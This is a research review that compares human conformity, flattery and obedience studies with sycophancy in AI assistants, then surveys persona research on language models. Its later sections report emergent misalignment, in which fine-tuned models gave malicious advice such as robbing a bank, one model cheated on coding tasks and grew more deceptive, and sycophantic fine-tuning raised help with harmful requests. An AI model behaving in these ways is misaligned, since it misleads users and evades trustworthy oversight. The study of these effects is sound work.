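The psychologist Solomon Asch devised the best-known test of yielding in the 1950s. A participant sits in a group and judges which of three lines is as long as a reference line. The others work for the experimenter and sometimes all give the same wrong answer aloud. As with the model that repeats 18 − 12 = 5, the right answer is available but somebody else is confidently wrong.

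Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern, with 202 participants in the final analysis. Each participant sat with five confederates and answered fifth. The confederates gave a wrong answer on six of the ten trials, and participants who received no payment for accuracy followed them 33% of the time, close to Asch's 36.8%. When the confederates answered correctly, almost nobody made a mistake.

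Paying one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced the errors to about 25%, so some people had been withholding an answer they could work out. Those who still went along may have doubted what they saw, or may have thought a franc too little to justify disagreeing openly.

The group had an even larger effect on opinions. 72% of participants said that Swiss trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29% when the confederates said they should not. The average difference across five political questions was 38 percentage points.

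Agreeableness didn't predict who gave in to the group when judging the lines, which weakens the case that sycophancy is an excess of agreeableness. Franzen and Mader had expected open-minded people to conform less, and openness was the only Big Five trait with a statistically significant effect. A stronger need for approval went with slightly more conformity among women but not among men.

The result isn't decisive, because the study measured agreeableness with only two questions and could easily have missed a small effect, though probably not a large one. With 202 people, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. If half the variation in the two-question score is noise, the observed correlation shrinks to 0.14 and the chance of detecting it falls to about 50%.

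An experiment with a longer questionnaire did find a relation. In *Assessing relationships between conformity and meta-traits in an Asch-like paradigm* (Kosloff, Irish and colleagues, 2017), participants rated unfunny cartoons, either alone (103 people) or among confederates who claimed to find them funny (102 people). The confederates raised the ratings most among people high in Stability, a blend of high agreeableness, high conscientiousness and low neuroticism. Franzen and Mader report that agreeableness by itself was also related to conformity. The participants were female students, and the task was about taste. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* links Stability to following social norms, which would place this kind of yielding closer to politeness than to compassion.

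In a third experiment, *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) examined how social pressure shifted people's views on a local political issue. Those who yielded were more conscientious, more neurotic and more conservative than those who did not. Mallinson and Hatemi do not list agreeableness among the differences. Their finding on neuroticism is the opposite of what Kosloff and colleagues' blend implies, but with only 58 participants it could be a fluke.

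Kosloff and colleagues associate conscientiousness with yielding to a group, as do Mallinson and Hatemi, but Bernardin and colleagues found that conscientious students marked more harshly. If these results hold up, the people who go along with a group are often not the people who give everyone top marks, which is a problem for any theory that treats sycophancy as a single human disposition.

The situation also mattered far more than personality. A unanimous group raised the error rate from almost nothing to a third, while agreeable and disagreeable people differed little or not at all. But five strangers sitting in a row exert a different kind of pressure from one user typing "are you sure?", and naming the wrong line hurts nobody, unlike obeying an order to harm someone. None of these experiments had a participant argue with one insistent person, which is the situation the compliance facet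 describes and one an assistant often faces.

### Flattery at work

Workplace psychologists call flattery for advantage ingratiation. It is a form of impression management, the effort to control how other people see oneself. *Impression management in the interview* (Bourdage, 2012), a thesis on 158 management students, gives flattery and opinion conformity (agreeing with someone in order to be liked) as examples of ingratiation. So agreement can be a tactic as well as a product of high compliance. An applicant who changes their mind as soon as the interviewer frowns may be timid, or may be trying to improve their chances of getting the job.

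Low Honesty-Humility was the main personality predictor of impression management in the interviews. Subtle ingratiation improved applicants' performance, but explicit ingratiation hurt it. Applicants who learned from experience would therefore flatter less obviously, without necessarily becoming more honest.

Bourdage, Wiltshire and Lee (2015), in *Personality and Workplace Impression Management*, studied five kinds of impression management in two samples, of 176 and 366 people. In both samples, they found what they describe as a strong negative relation between Honesty-Humility and what the five kinds had in common. Agreeableness and other traits helped explain only what was specific to individual tactics. The results rest on people's own reports of their tactics, and someone who admits to being greedy may also be more willing to admit to flattering the boss.

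In a subset of 100 people, coworkers' descriptions did not significantly match people's own accounts of any of the five behaviours, or of their Honesty-Humility, although coworkers judged other personality traits adequately. Close acquaintances had judged Honesty-Humility much better in Ashton and Lee's student sample. Colleagues may see mostly behaviour meant to impress, whereas friends see how someone behaves when there is nothing to gain. A user who meets an assistant in one conversation after another is arguably in the colleague's position.

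### The same words from different motives

Six people in an office might all call the meal-delivery plan exciting for different reasons, and a transcript of their answers would not show those reasons. One hates arguments, another feels sorry for a colleague whose last venture failed, and a third wants a job in the new company. The fourth was brought up to say something nice, the fifth likes everybody's ideas, and the sixth has read only the first page.

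The table lists possible motives for sycophantic words, each with a situation that should distinguish it from the others. "People-pleasing" means habitually putting others' approval ahead of one's own judgement or needs. The last column contains predictions, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Motive | Trait or facet | Typical behaviour | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
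| Keeping the peace | High compliance | Drops a correct answer when someone insists | The correct answer returns once the pressure is off |
| Good manners | High politeness | Pays the compliment that custom expects | The compliments stop where custom favours blunt criticism |
| Sparing feelings | High compassion | Inflates feedback for someone who is upset | The inflation grows with the listener's distress, and may shrink if they badly need the truth |
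| Winning favours | Low straightforwardness, low Honesty-Humility | Flatters and agrees with people who can reward it | The flattery stops when the listener has nothing to offer |
| People-pleasing | Strong need for approval, which is not a facet of agreeableness | Agrees with whoever is present | The agreement needs no material reward, but stops when the speaker is anonymous |
| Thinking well of people | High trust | Rates most work highly | The private rating is just as high |
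| Saving effort | Low conscientiousness | Approves without checking | The praise fades when the rater has to give reasons |
| Doubting oneself | No clear facet | Adopts the majority's answer | The wrong answer persists in private |

Compassion has the best experimental support of these as a cause of false praise, because when Lupoli and colleagues changed how sorry the students felt, the ratings changed too. The evidence that people low in Honesty-Humility flatter more is correlational, but it comes from several samples and fits how such people divided money in the dictator game. Compliance has the weakest support because hardly anyone has tested it.

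Different motives need different remedies. Someone who keeps the peace needs practice in holding a position under pressure, but that would not help a compassionate person who praised the essay before anyone objected. Removing the reward should stop a favour-seeker but make no difference to the students who inflated ratings anonymously. A trusting or careless rater needs to examine the work more carefully.

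The human studies have not yet tested whether people still tell kind lies when the listener needs the truth, which would be the most useful test for the comparison with assistants. Researchers could easily do this by repeating the essay experiment and varying whether participants are told that the writer has a great deal to lose from a bad essay or nothing at all, and whether the writer is bereaved or cheerful. If compassion is concern for a person's whole welfare, participants should inflate their ratings less as the stakes rise, even for a bereaved writer. If it is mainly a reaction to visible pain, they should inflate the bereaved writer's rating however high the stakes are.

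## Studies of moral limits in agreeable people

A person who inflates the rating of a bad essay to spare its writer's feelings might still refuse to hurt anyone. Evidence that agreeable people have such limits is mixed. Polite people are somewhat more likely than others to condemn harmful acts whatever good might come of them. But when a television host told people to keep giving a man electric shocks, the more agreeable people tended to continue longer.

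### Polite people and moral rules

Moral psychologists distinguish two ways of judging an act. A consequentialist judgement depends on the act's results, so a lie is acceptable if it does more good than harm. A deontological judgement depends on whether the act breaks a moral rule or violates someone's rights. A firm moral limit is deontological, because a person who has one doesn't reconsider it whenever somebody offers a good enough reason.

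In *Personality and moral judgment*, Smillie, Katic and Laham (2020) looked for the personality traits that go with each kind of judgement. In their first study, 562 online workers read about 14 questionable acts, such as killing, lying and breaking a promise. They rated each act as never permissible (1 point), permissible if it would produce more good than bad (2 points) or obligatory in that case (3 points), so a low average means that a person holds strict rules. The workers also completed DeYoung and colleagues' scales, which score politeness and compassion separately.

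However, a low average could come from either a strong attachment to rules or little interest in consequences. In the second study, which separated the two, 254 Australian students read ten scenarios, each in two versions, and judged whether a harmful act was appropriate. In one scenario, a driver can swerve to avoid killing a mother and child. In the "incongruent" version, swerving kills an elderly woman, so it saves more lives but breaks the rule against killing. In the "congruent" version, swerving kills a group of schoolchildren, so it breaks the rule and also kills more people.

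Suppose that consequences settle a student's answer with probability C, and that when they don't, the rule against harm settles it with probability D. The student will reject the harmful act in a congruent scenario with probability C + (1 − C)D, because either consideration is enough. In an incongruent scenario, only the rule leads to rejection, so the probability is (1 − C)D. Subtracting the second from the first gives

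C = p(reject | congruent) − p(reject | incongruent)

D = p(reject | incongruent) / (1 − C)

A student who rejects the act in nine of the ten congruent scenarios and six of the ten incongruent ones has C = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. (The accepted manuscript prints "appropriate" where the first term needs "inappropriate". This is evidently a slip, since the printed formula does not give the values in the manuscript's own examples.)

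In both studies, politeness and compassion each correlated with stricter rules. Smillie and colleagues then put all ten aspects of the Big Five into one regression, which in effect compares people who differ in one aspect but match on the other nine. The last column of the table gives the results in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Aspect | Correlation | Effect with the other nine aspects held constant |
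|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency about questionable acts (workers) | Politeness | −0.27 | −0.24 (−0.36 to −0.12) |
| Leniency about questionable acts (workers) | Compassion | −0.21 | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.02) |
| Rule-based judgement, D (students) | Politeness | 0.26 | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42) |
| Rule-based judgement, D (students) | Compassion | 0.24 | 0.04 (−0.12 to 0.20) |

Among the students, the relation with compassion almost disappeared once Smillie and colleagues accounted for politeness and the other aspects. Compassion may still contribute a little. When they entered only politeness and compassion, compassion had a weaker effect than politeness and fell just short of their strict threshold for significance (p < 0.005).

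The politeness effect is modest. At a correlation of 0.26, about 58 of every 100 people above the median for politeness would also be above the median for rule-based judgement. The human measure closest to a model's refusal rate is the raw share of incongruent scenarios in which a student rejected the harmful act. The effect of politeness on this share was weaker, at 0.19, and missed the significance threshold (p = 0.03).

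There is also a confound, because rejecting the act always meant doing nothing, so polite people might simply be reluctant to intervene. Smillie and colleagues doubt this, partly because of an experiment by Kroneisen and Heck that distinguished respect for moral norms from a preference for inaction. Honesty-Humility, the HEXACO trait closest to politeness, was associated with respect for moral norms but not with a preference for inaction. In the running example, reluctance to act would be enough to make the assistant refuse to help injure a rival, but not enough to make it volunteer that the meal-delivery plan loses money.

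### Why deference might carry rules

Moral strictness goes with politeness, the deferential half of agreeableness, rather than with the sympathetic half. Politeness, as DeYoung and colleagues measure it, already combines deferring to people with not exploiting them. Smillie and colleagues suggest that respect for social rules connects the two. On this account, children do not automatically feel that forbidden acts are wrong, so they learn moral rules from people who matter to them. An adult may then condemn lying largely because they respect society's disapproval of it.

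In an article for Psyche, an online magazine, Smillie and a co-author suggest that agreeable people may think of morality as firm, socially sanctioned rules about care and fairness. Such a person might defer to a pushy colleague in every argument but still refuse to falsify the accounts for them, deferring to the rule instead.

Findings at the antagonistic end of the trait also fit this account. Smillie and colleagues cite research linking psychopathic traits to much weaker rule-based judgement (r of about −0.50). People with these traits also cared less about consequences. Older tests had hidden this because they counted indifference to rules as concern for the greater good.

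But Smillie and colleagues did not test the explanation. They recommend measuring people's attachment to social norms directly, and they note that disgust could also play a part. Their studies also recorded only opinions about imagined acts, which people can express without giving anything up. If the explanation is right, a person who keeps a rule out of deference may break it when someone with more authority than the rule tells them to.

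This strictness might even discourage flattery. Lying was one of the 14 acts, and someone who believed that lying is never permissible could not call a business plan exciting if they thought it was hopeless. However, Smillie and colleagues report only the average over all 14 acts, so polite people might be strict about killing but not about insincere compliments.

### Moral conviction under group pressure

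A moral opinion is more useful as a limit if the person keeps it when others disagree. In *Opposing torture*, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) recruited students who opposed using techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. The students first rated, from 1 to 5, how much their view reflected their core moral values and their beliefs about right and wrong.

In the laboratory, each student believed they were meeting four others online before a face-to-face discussion, but the others did not exist. Opinions attributed to them appeared one by one on the student's computer, and in one version of the experiment all four supported torture. The student answered last, on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), then clicked a button that supposedly disconnected them from the group and answered again in private.

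The 163 students in the analysis started at −2.28 on average. In front of the group they averaged −0.20, close to neutral, and 80% of them expressed less opposition than before. Each extra point of moral conviction was associated with 0.32 points less movement, after accounting for how certain the students were, how important the issue was to them and how religious their view was. Students at the top of the conviction scale would therefore move about 1.3 points less than those at the bottom, compared with an average shift of 2.1. Conviction reduced the group's effect but did not eliminate it, and it explained only 2% of the differences in what students told the group.

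A single ally helped considerably. In the other version of the experiment, one of the four imaginary students slightly opposed torture, and participants ended up 0.86 points more opposed to it than those who faced a unanimous group.

The students' private answers averaged −0.23, so their opposition did not return once the pressure ended. This suggests that they had not merely been keeping the peace. But they had just committed themselves in front of the group and still expected to meet it, which may have discouraged them from changing their answers again.

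Some of the shift could be a statistical artefact. Aramovich and colleagues selected only students who initially opposed torture, and people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, even if nobody disagrees with them. The experiment had no group that answered again without pressure, so the size of this drift is unknown, but the drift cannot explain why having one ally made so much difference.

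Aramovich and colleagues did not measure agreeableness, so their experiment does not show whether agreeable people hold their moral views with more or less conviction. They also describe earlier work by Hornsey and colleagues, in which students with strong convictions said they were more willing to speak out when told that most of their university disagreed. The students' behaviour did not change in the same way.

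### Conformity on questions of right and wrong

Researchers have adapted Asch's line-length experiment to moral questions. *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) describes an early version, run by Kundu and Cummins in 2013, in which participants answered moral dilemmas either alone or among confederates. The confederates' answers shifted participants' judgements both of acts that people usually permit and of acts they usually condemn. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012) found in *Conformorality* that people conform even on moral norms, especially when the social presence of others is strong. According to Bocian and colleagues, participants in that study conformed less on moral norms than on norms of etiquette and decency.

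In their first experiment, Bocian and colleagues asked 103 Polish students to judge at home whether the people in 20 short descriptions were mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later, the students judged the same people aloud after three confederates, who always gave the opposite of the student's earlier answer. The students changed their answers 43% of the time.

The researchers deliberately chose mild offences, such as talking back to a teacher, so many students probably had no firm view. Some would have changed a two-option answer after two weeks anyway, and the study had no group without confederates to measure how many. Still, the students switched less often about people who had harmed someone (32%) than about people who had been unfair (52%) or disloyal (48%). Limits that concern other people's safety may therefore be among the firmer ones. A follow-up in virtual reality supports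 this only weakly. Participants switched 25% of the time about people who had harmed someone, and only disobedience to authority had a significantly higher rate, at 37%.

Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2024) used harsher cases and did include people who answered alone. They put moral dilemmas to 120 adults over Zoom, and some participants answered after four confederates. One dilemma asked whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. Nobody who answered alone approved, but 15% approved after hearing the four confederates do so. Another asked whether a clinic director may stop the treatment keeping a woman alive to spare two patients two days of nausea. Approval rose from 5% among people who answered alone to 23% among those who answered after the confederates.

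A few minutes with strangers led some people to endorse killing a patient, which suggests that almost any moral limit people state will be abandoned by some of them under pressure. But 85% still rejected the killing, and the pressure had a statistically significant effect in only four of the eight dilemmas that tested it. By comparison, participants in Asch's line-judgment experiments, where a wrong answer harmed nobody, went along with the group's wrong answer about a third of the time.

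The direction of the pressure might matter, but later studies have not supported the finding in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* (Bostyn and Roets, 2016) that people conform to deontological majorities but not to consequentialist ones. Three of the four significant effects in the Zoom experiment were shifts towards sacrificing someone, and *Moral Conformity and Individual Traits* (Fedorov, 2025) found no difference between the two directions. The asymmetry would have been reassuring, because it would mean that groups can talk people into a moral rule more easily than out of one.

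Fedorov's study also comes closest of these experiments to directly testing the claim about agreeable people. It measured personality and moral conformity in the same 252 people, whose average age was about 20. They answered dilemmas under what Fedorov calls passive social pressure, meaning that they learned what other people thought but nobody argued with them. About a third (34%) conformed markedly in at least one direction. How much they conformed was not related to any of the Big Five traits or to social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in a good light.

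Agreeable people conformed neither more nor less than others, which counts against both the idea that they are pushovers on moral questions and the idea that their politeness gives them unusually firm limits. However, two opposite effects could have cancelled out within the broad trait. Politeness, for example, could attach people both to the rule and to the majority. Passive pressure also may not bring out people-pleasing at all, because disagreeing with a set of opinions doesn't risk disappointing someone, as disagreeing with a colleague in person does.

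### Electric shocks on a television show

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake, and many continued to the highest level. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) studied people who had taken part in a French version of this experiment, staged as the pilot of a game show.

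Each participant arrived at a television studio with a man who was secretly working for the researchers. A rigged draw always made the participant the questioner. The man was strapped to a chair in a closed chamber and had to recall 27 pairs of words. He followed a script and gave 24 wrong answers. For each wrong answer, the questioner pulled a handle to deliver a shock 20 volts stronger than the last, up to 460. Recorded grunts began at 80 volts, followed by cries, refusals and pleas to stop, then silence after 420 volts.

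A well-known weather presenter hosted the show. If a questioner hesitated, she gave up to five prompts, which included telling them that the rules required them to continue and that the production took all responsibility. There was no prize money to lose because this was supposedly a trial of the game. In the standard version, 81% of the questioners continued to the end.

Bègue and colleagues telephoned the questioners about eight months later, leaving out a small group whose host had walked off the set. They presented the call as an opinion poll and did not mention the show. The 66 participants described themselves with 40 adjectives that cover the Big Five. People who were more agreeable had given stronger shocks (a rank correlation of 0.26), as had people who were more conscientious (0.34). A rank correlation compares the order of people's scores, which suits data in which most people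 are bunched at the maximum. Extraversion, neuroticism and openness were not detectably related to shock strength.

Bègue and colleagues predicted both results. They reasoned that agreeable people avoid upsetting others and comply easily, and they cite a doctoral study in which agreeable people were more easily persuaded whether the arguments were good or bad. Of the human findings, theirs is the most troubling for the analogy with assistants because it links pleasantness to causing harm on request.

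The evidence is thin, however. The 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from 0.03 to 0.47, so the true relation could be almost nothing or strong. For conscientiousness, it runs from 0.11 to 0.54. The p-values were 0.039 for agreeableness and 0.006 for conscientiousness, and neither would have met the threshold Smillie and colleagues set. Bègue and colleagues also mention another experiment, by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, in which standard personality measures failed to distinguish people who obeyed an unethical request from people who refused.

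Another weakness is that participants described their personalities after the show, and taking part could have changed their answers. Someone who had shocked a screaming man might later have insisted on being kind and responsible. This would produce the same correlations, but with the behavior influencing the self-descriptions rather than personality influencing the behavior. Bègue and colleagues consider a large change unlikely because personality is fairly stable and eight months had passed, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

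With forty adjectives for five traits, the list also has too few to score facets or aspects, so the result does not show that people high in compliance give stronger shocks. The agreeableness adjectives in the English original are mostly about warmth, such as "kind", "sympathetic" and "cold", with only a few like "cooperative" and "rude". Compliance or politeness could explain the result, since both involve deference, but it might also reflect sympathy for a host who seemed to need the pilot to go well.

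### Questionnaires about people-pleasing

Agreeableness is only an approximate measure of people-pleasing, the habit of putting other people's approval first. An agreeable person may cooperate because they like others, without caring much about being liked. Psychologists have built scales that measure people-pleasing more closely.

One questionnaire measures sociotropy, the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's term for an excessive investment in other people's acceptance. It includes worry about disapproval, fear of separation and efforts to please. Another measures unmitigated communion, which the psychologists Vicki Helgeson and Heidi Fritz describe as a focus on others to the exclusion of oneself. They distinguish it from ordinary communion, a warm concern for others that does not require self-neglect. More recent questionnaires measure people-pleasing explicitly.

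Researchers developed these scales mainly to study distress. Beck was interested in who becomes depressed, and Helgeson and Fritz in why caring about others makes some people suffer. A typical high scorer can't say no to a friend who wants help moving house, but a high score doesn't show whether that person could refuse to help a friend commit fraud.

The studies of moral judgement, obedience and conformity have the opposite gap. Smillie, Bègue, Aramovich and their colleagues report no people-pleasing score for their participants. Fedorov's measure of social desirability is related to wanting approval, but it does not measure habitually giving way. The idea that habitual people-pleasing coexists with firm moral limits is therefore an inference from a link between politeness and strict judgement in one set of people and a link between agreeableness and yielding in others. The inference is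 plausible, because the two tendencies would have to be strongly opposed for the combination to be rare, but these results do not show how common the combination is.

### A clear rule or an accepted authority

Agreeable people may keep to their moral limits when a clear rule forbids an act but give them up when an authority they accept orders it, which would reconcile the findings. Smillie and colleagues' participants had a rule to apply and nobody told them to break it, and the polite ones applied it more strictly. Bègue and colleagues' participants faced a host who was entitled to direct the show.

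Participants in the game show already had a moral rule to follow, since everyone knows that one should not hurt a man who is begging to be let go. But the host gave them a competing rule ("the rules say you must go on") and an excuse for breaking the first one. A person who follows moral rules because society approves of them could easily be confused when someone who seems to represent society, with cameras and an audience, demands the opposite.

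The participants whose host left provide some support for this explanation. The host walked off when the shocks reached 80 volts, and only 28% then continued to the end, so most did not want to go on hurting the man once nobody was urging them to. But there were only seven of these participants, and Bègue and colleagues left them out of the personality analysis, so it is unknown whether the agreeable ones stopped soonest, as this explanation would predict.

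Another version of the show tested whether a clear reminder of the rule would help. At 120 volts, a production assistant ran on stage and said that the game was too immoral to continue. The host overruled the assistant, and 74% of the questioners still went to the end, which was not significantly different from the 81% in the standard version. One ally had made a large difference to the students discussing torture, but they faced opposition only from peers. The contrast suggests that a moral objection may have little effect when someone in charge overrules it, although the comparison is loose because voicing an opinion is very different from pulling a handle.

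The results on peer pressure fit the proposed explanation less well. The confederates on Zoom had no authority over the participants, yet some participants followed them in approving of a killing. Most did not, and people gave way more readily on milder questions, so a clear prohibition does seem to help people resist. But the explanation would need to allow for moral limits that can weaken even when no one gives an order.

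A simpler explanation is that people are stricter in their judgements than in their behaviour. Smillie and colleagues collected judgements, while Bègue and colleagues recorded what people did under pressure, and politeness might predict judgements without having much influence on behaviour. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving the dilemmas to people with known politeness scores and telling half of them that a responsible official has authorised the harmful act. If authority explains the difference, politeness should predict strictness only in the group that isn't told about an official. If the difference is between judgement and behaviour, polite people should be stricter in both groups, because both are only making judgements.

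For now, the explanation based on rules and authority is a reasonable hypothesis with little direct support. No study described here varied an authority's orders while measuring politeness, and the evidence for the part about obedience comes from 66 telephone interviews. In that data, conscientiousness correlated more strongly with the shocks than agreeableness did, so some of the people who went to 460 volts may have cared more about finishing a job they had agreed to do than about pleasing the host.

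## What the human findings predict for training an assistant

The human findings can help a developer only if a language model has learned from human writing which traits go together, and if training it as an assistant moves it from one kind of character to another instead of changing a single habit. There is decent evidence for the first condition and mixed evidence for the second.

### Learning from text which traits go together

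In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, articles and conversations. Predicting a character's words is easier with some idea of what the character is like. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, a pretrained model completed a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some idea of what each of them wants and knows.

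Personality helps in the same way. Suppose a character flatters the boss on page one. A model that has learned how flatterers in books tend to behave will better predict how that character treats a colleague on page three, and it can learn this without anyone labeling the traits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, which makes them worth inferring.

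Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, compared how people and one language model relate personality traits to one another. They used volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on 385 scales, such as warm to cold, to calculate how strongly each pair of traits went together across characters. They then had the model, Qwen 2.5-7B, act out both ends of each scale and recorded the average difference in its internal activations. They treated this difference as the trait's direction inside the model, with similar directions indicating related traits. Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the human and model measures correlated at 0.77, or 0.71 without near-synonyms. The model's two main dimensions were intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of one another.

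Models learn some of this very early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found steering vectors for evil and sycophantic behaviour within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining. Adding a steering vector to a model's activations strengthens or weakens a behaviour, and such early vectors still worked on the finished assistant.

However, the map that Geng and colleagues recovered reflects people's impressions of characters, and people may rate a likeable character generously on everything. It also partly reflects how characters talk. When the researchers used the model's trait directions to judge characters from their quoted lines, Little John scored as cold because he speaks bluntly, although the volunteers saw him as a warm companion. A model could therefore link bluntness with coldness more strongly than the two are linked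 in the questionnaires.

### Selecting a character

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on examples of how an assistant should answer. According to *llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, most companies wanted a cheerful, friendly and helpful assistant, and left the model to infer "what kind of person acts like that". The model apparently inferred a person who always talks in a customer-service voice.

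Marks and colleagues turn this idea into a rule. For a training example in which the assistant gives answer y to input x, ask what sort of character would say y in response to x. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like updating a probability on new evidence:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character)

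Suppose the training data include praise for bad business plans, and only three characters could be giving it. The starting probabilities and chances of praise below are invented, and the calculation treats the examples as independent.

| Character | Before training | Chance of praising a bad plan | After one example | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind person who sometimes spares feelings | 50% | 0.3 | 29% | 1% |
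| Careless reader | 30% | 0.6 | 35% | 16% |
| Flatterer | 20% | 0.9 | 35% | 83% |

After five examples, the assistant is very probably a flatterer, and it is also more likely to do the other things flatterers do in human writing. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but they find the looser rule useful.

The best-known evidence that narrow training can change a model's general behavior is emergent misalignment, in which the model starts behaving badly outside the area it was trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice in a single field,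 such as health or law. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its answer began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they called the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a character the model could already imitate. Further training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

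The context of the training examples also matters. Marks and colleagues report that when the user in the examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code does not make the model broadly malicious. This result is hard to explain if training only changes a coding habit. We would expect it if training changes which character the model adopts, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

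Narrow training doesn't always change the whole character, though. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly malicious. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

Persona selection may also be too flexible a theory. In the LessWrong comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader argued that the theory could equally have explained the opposite result, a model that stayed friendly after training on insecure code, because most people who write such code are badly trained rather than malicious. A co-author replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately unsafe, and mentioned a model that was trained to use outdated names for birds and began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The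 reader conceded that the bird result was harder to explain both ways but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance. Findings about human personality can supply some, because psychologists published the correlations before anyone trained these assistants.

### Half a standard deviation or nothing

Let z₁ and z₂ be a character's scores on two traits, in standard deviations from the average, and let r be their correlation across a population of characters. The best straight-line prediction of z₂ is b × z₁, where b is the number that makes the average squared error smallest. That error is

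average of (z₂ − bz₁)² = 1 − 2br + b²

because each score has a variance of 1 and the average of z₁ × z₂ is r. The error is smallest when b = r, so

expected change in z₂ = r × change in z₁

If training replaces the assistant with a character that is one standard deviation lower on one trait, a second trait that correlates with the first at 0.50 should fall by half a standard deviation. The second trait should not change if training edits only a narrow habit.

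The two readings predict different side effects from training an assistant to give way less. Suppose a developer lowers the assistant's compliance by one standard deviation. Under the selection reading, the correlations implied by DeYoung and colleagues' data predict that straightforwardness will fall by 0.48 standard deviations and altruism by 0.44, so the assistant would also become less sincere and less kind. Under the local reading, compliance would fall without changing the other two traits.

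The half is an average, and about 28% of characters one standard deviation below average on the first trait are still above average on the second. A single trained model is therefore weak evidence, and a proper test needs many training runs. The test also needs a unit, since a single model has no standard deviation. One could give the model many personas and use the spread of their behaviour as the unit. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to the right measurement. It steered models on one Big Five trait at a time and calculated how far the other traits moved per unit of intended change, but the predictions here mostly concern facets and aspects rather than whole traits.

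Most other research follows one behaviour across different settings, which is a separate question. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to be sycophantic about legal questions and tested them on finance, security and sports. Sycophancy in the new subjects rose almost one for one with sycophancy about law, while unsafe advice generally spread less completely. Sycophancy can therefore spread from one subject to others, but it could spread to every subject without affecting kindness.

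In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models under various standing instructions. The new behaviour carried over to other instructions more when the internal representation of the instruction used in training was closer to the default assistant's. This suggests that fine-tuning the default assistant will have wide effects, at least on the behaviour being trained.

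Research on models' internal representations supports the local reading, beyond the finding that agreement and praise can be adjusted separately. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research in which the direction for sycophancy was independent of the one for truthfulness, and *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that the directions for the Big Five traits were nearly at right angles. Steering a model along one direction therefore need not move it along another. But fine-tuning can move a model along several directions at once, so it may still have side effects.

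### Prediction 1: more warmth brings more sycophancy, but not more help with harm

People inflated their ratings for a bereaved writer, and compassionate people judged questionable acts slightly more strictly than others. Altruism and compassion correlate at 0.65, so an assistant one standard deviation more compassionate should also be about two-thirds of a standard deviation more altruistic. It would probably praise more bad plans but be no more willing to help injure a rival.

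Training an assistant to be warm might make it readier to say yes in general, so that it becomes more sycophantic and also complies with more harmful requests. This is a serious possibility, since agreeable game-show contestants gave stronger shocks. Alternatively, warmth might affect only the assistant's tone, and not its sycophancy or refusals.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of one model on the same answers in a warm or a neutral tone, then counting the false claims each copy endorses, the bad plans it praises and the harmful requests it fulfils. The neutral copy is a necessary control because *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found that giving a model any persona often made it less sycophantic than giving it none. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) report encouraging results from a partial test in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*. When they fine-tuned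 models to be sycophantic, the models' scores rose by less than five percentage points on several measures of misalignment, including help with harmful requests. The test is partial because they trained sycophancy directly and not warmth.

### Prediction 2: training in frankness reduces sycophancy without loss of care

In the essay experiments, people who cared more about honesty inflated their feedback less. Straightforwardness also correlates with altruism at 0.40, so a franker assistant should be slightly kinder. But straightforwardness correlates with compliance at 0.48, so a franker assistant should also be more yielding. Frankness training is therefore more likely to reduce undeserved praise than to stop the assistant from abandoning correct answers under pressure, which it might even make worse.

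The rival prediction is that training an assistant to be frank will also make it cold, because blunt characters in fiction often sound cold. In that case, the tone of the training examples could determine whether the assistant becomes cold. A reply that only lists a plan's faults suggests a harsh critic, but one that also offers to rework the prices suggests a good friend.

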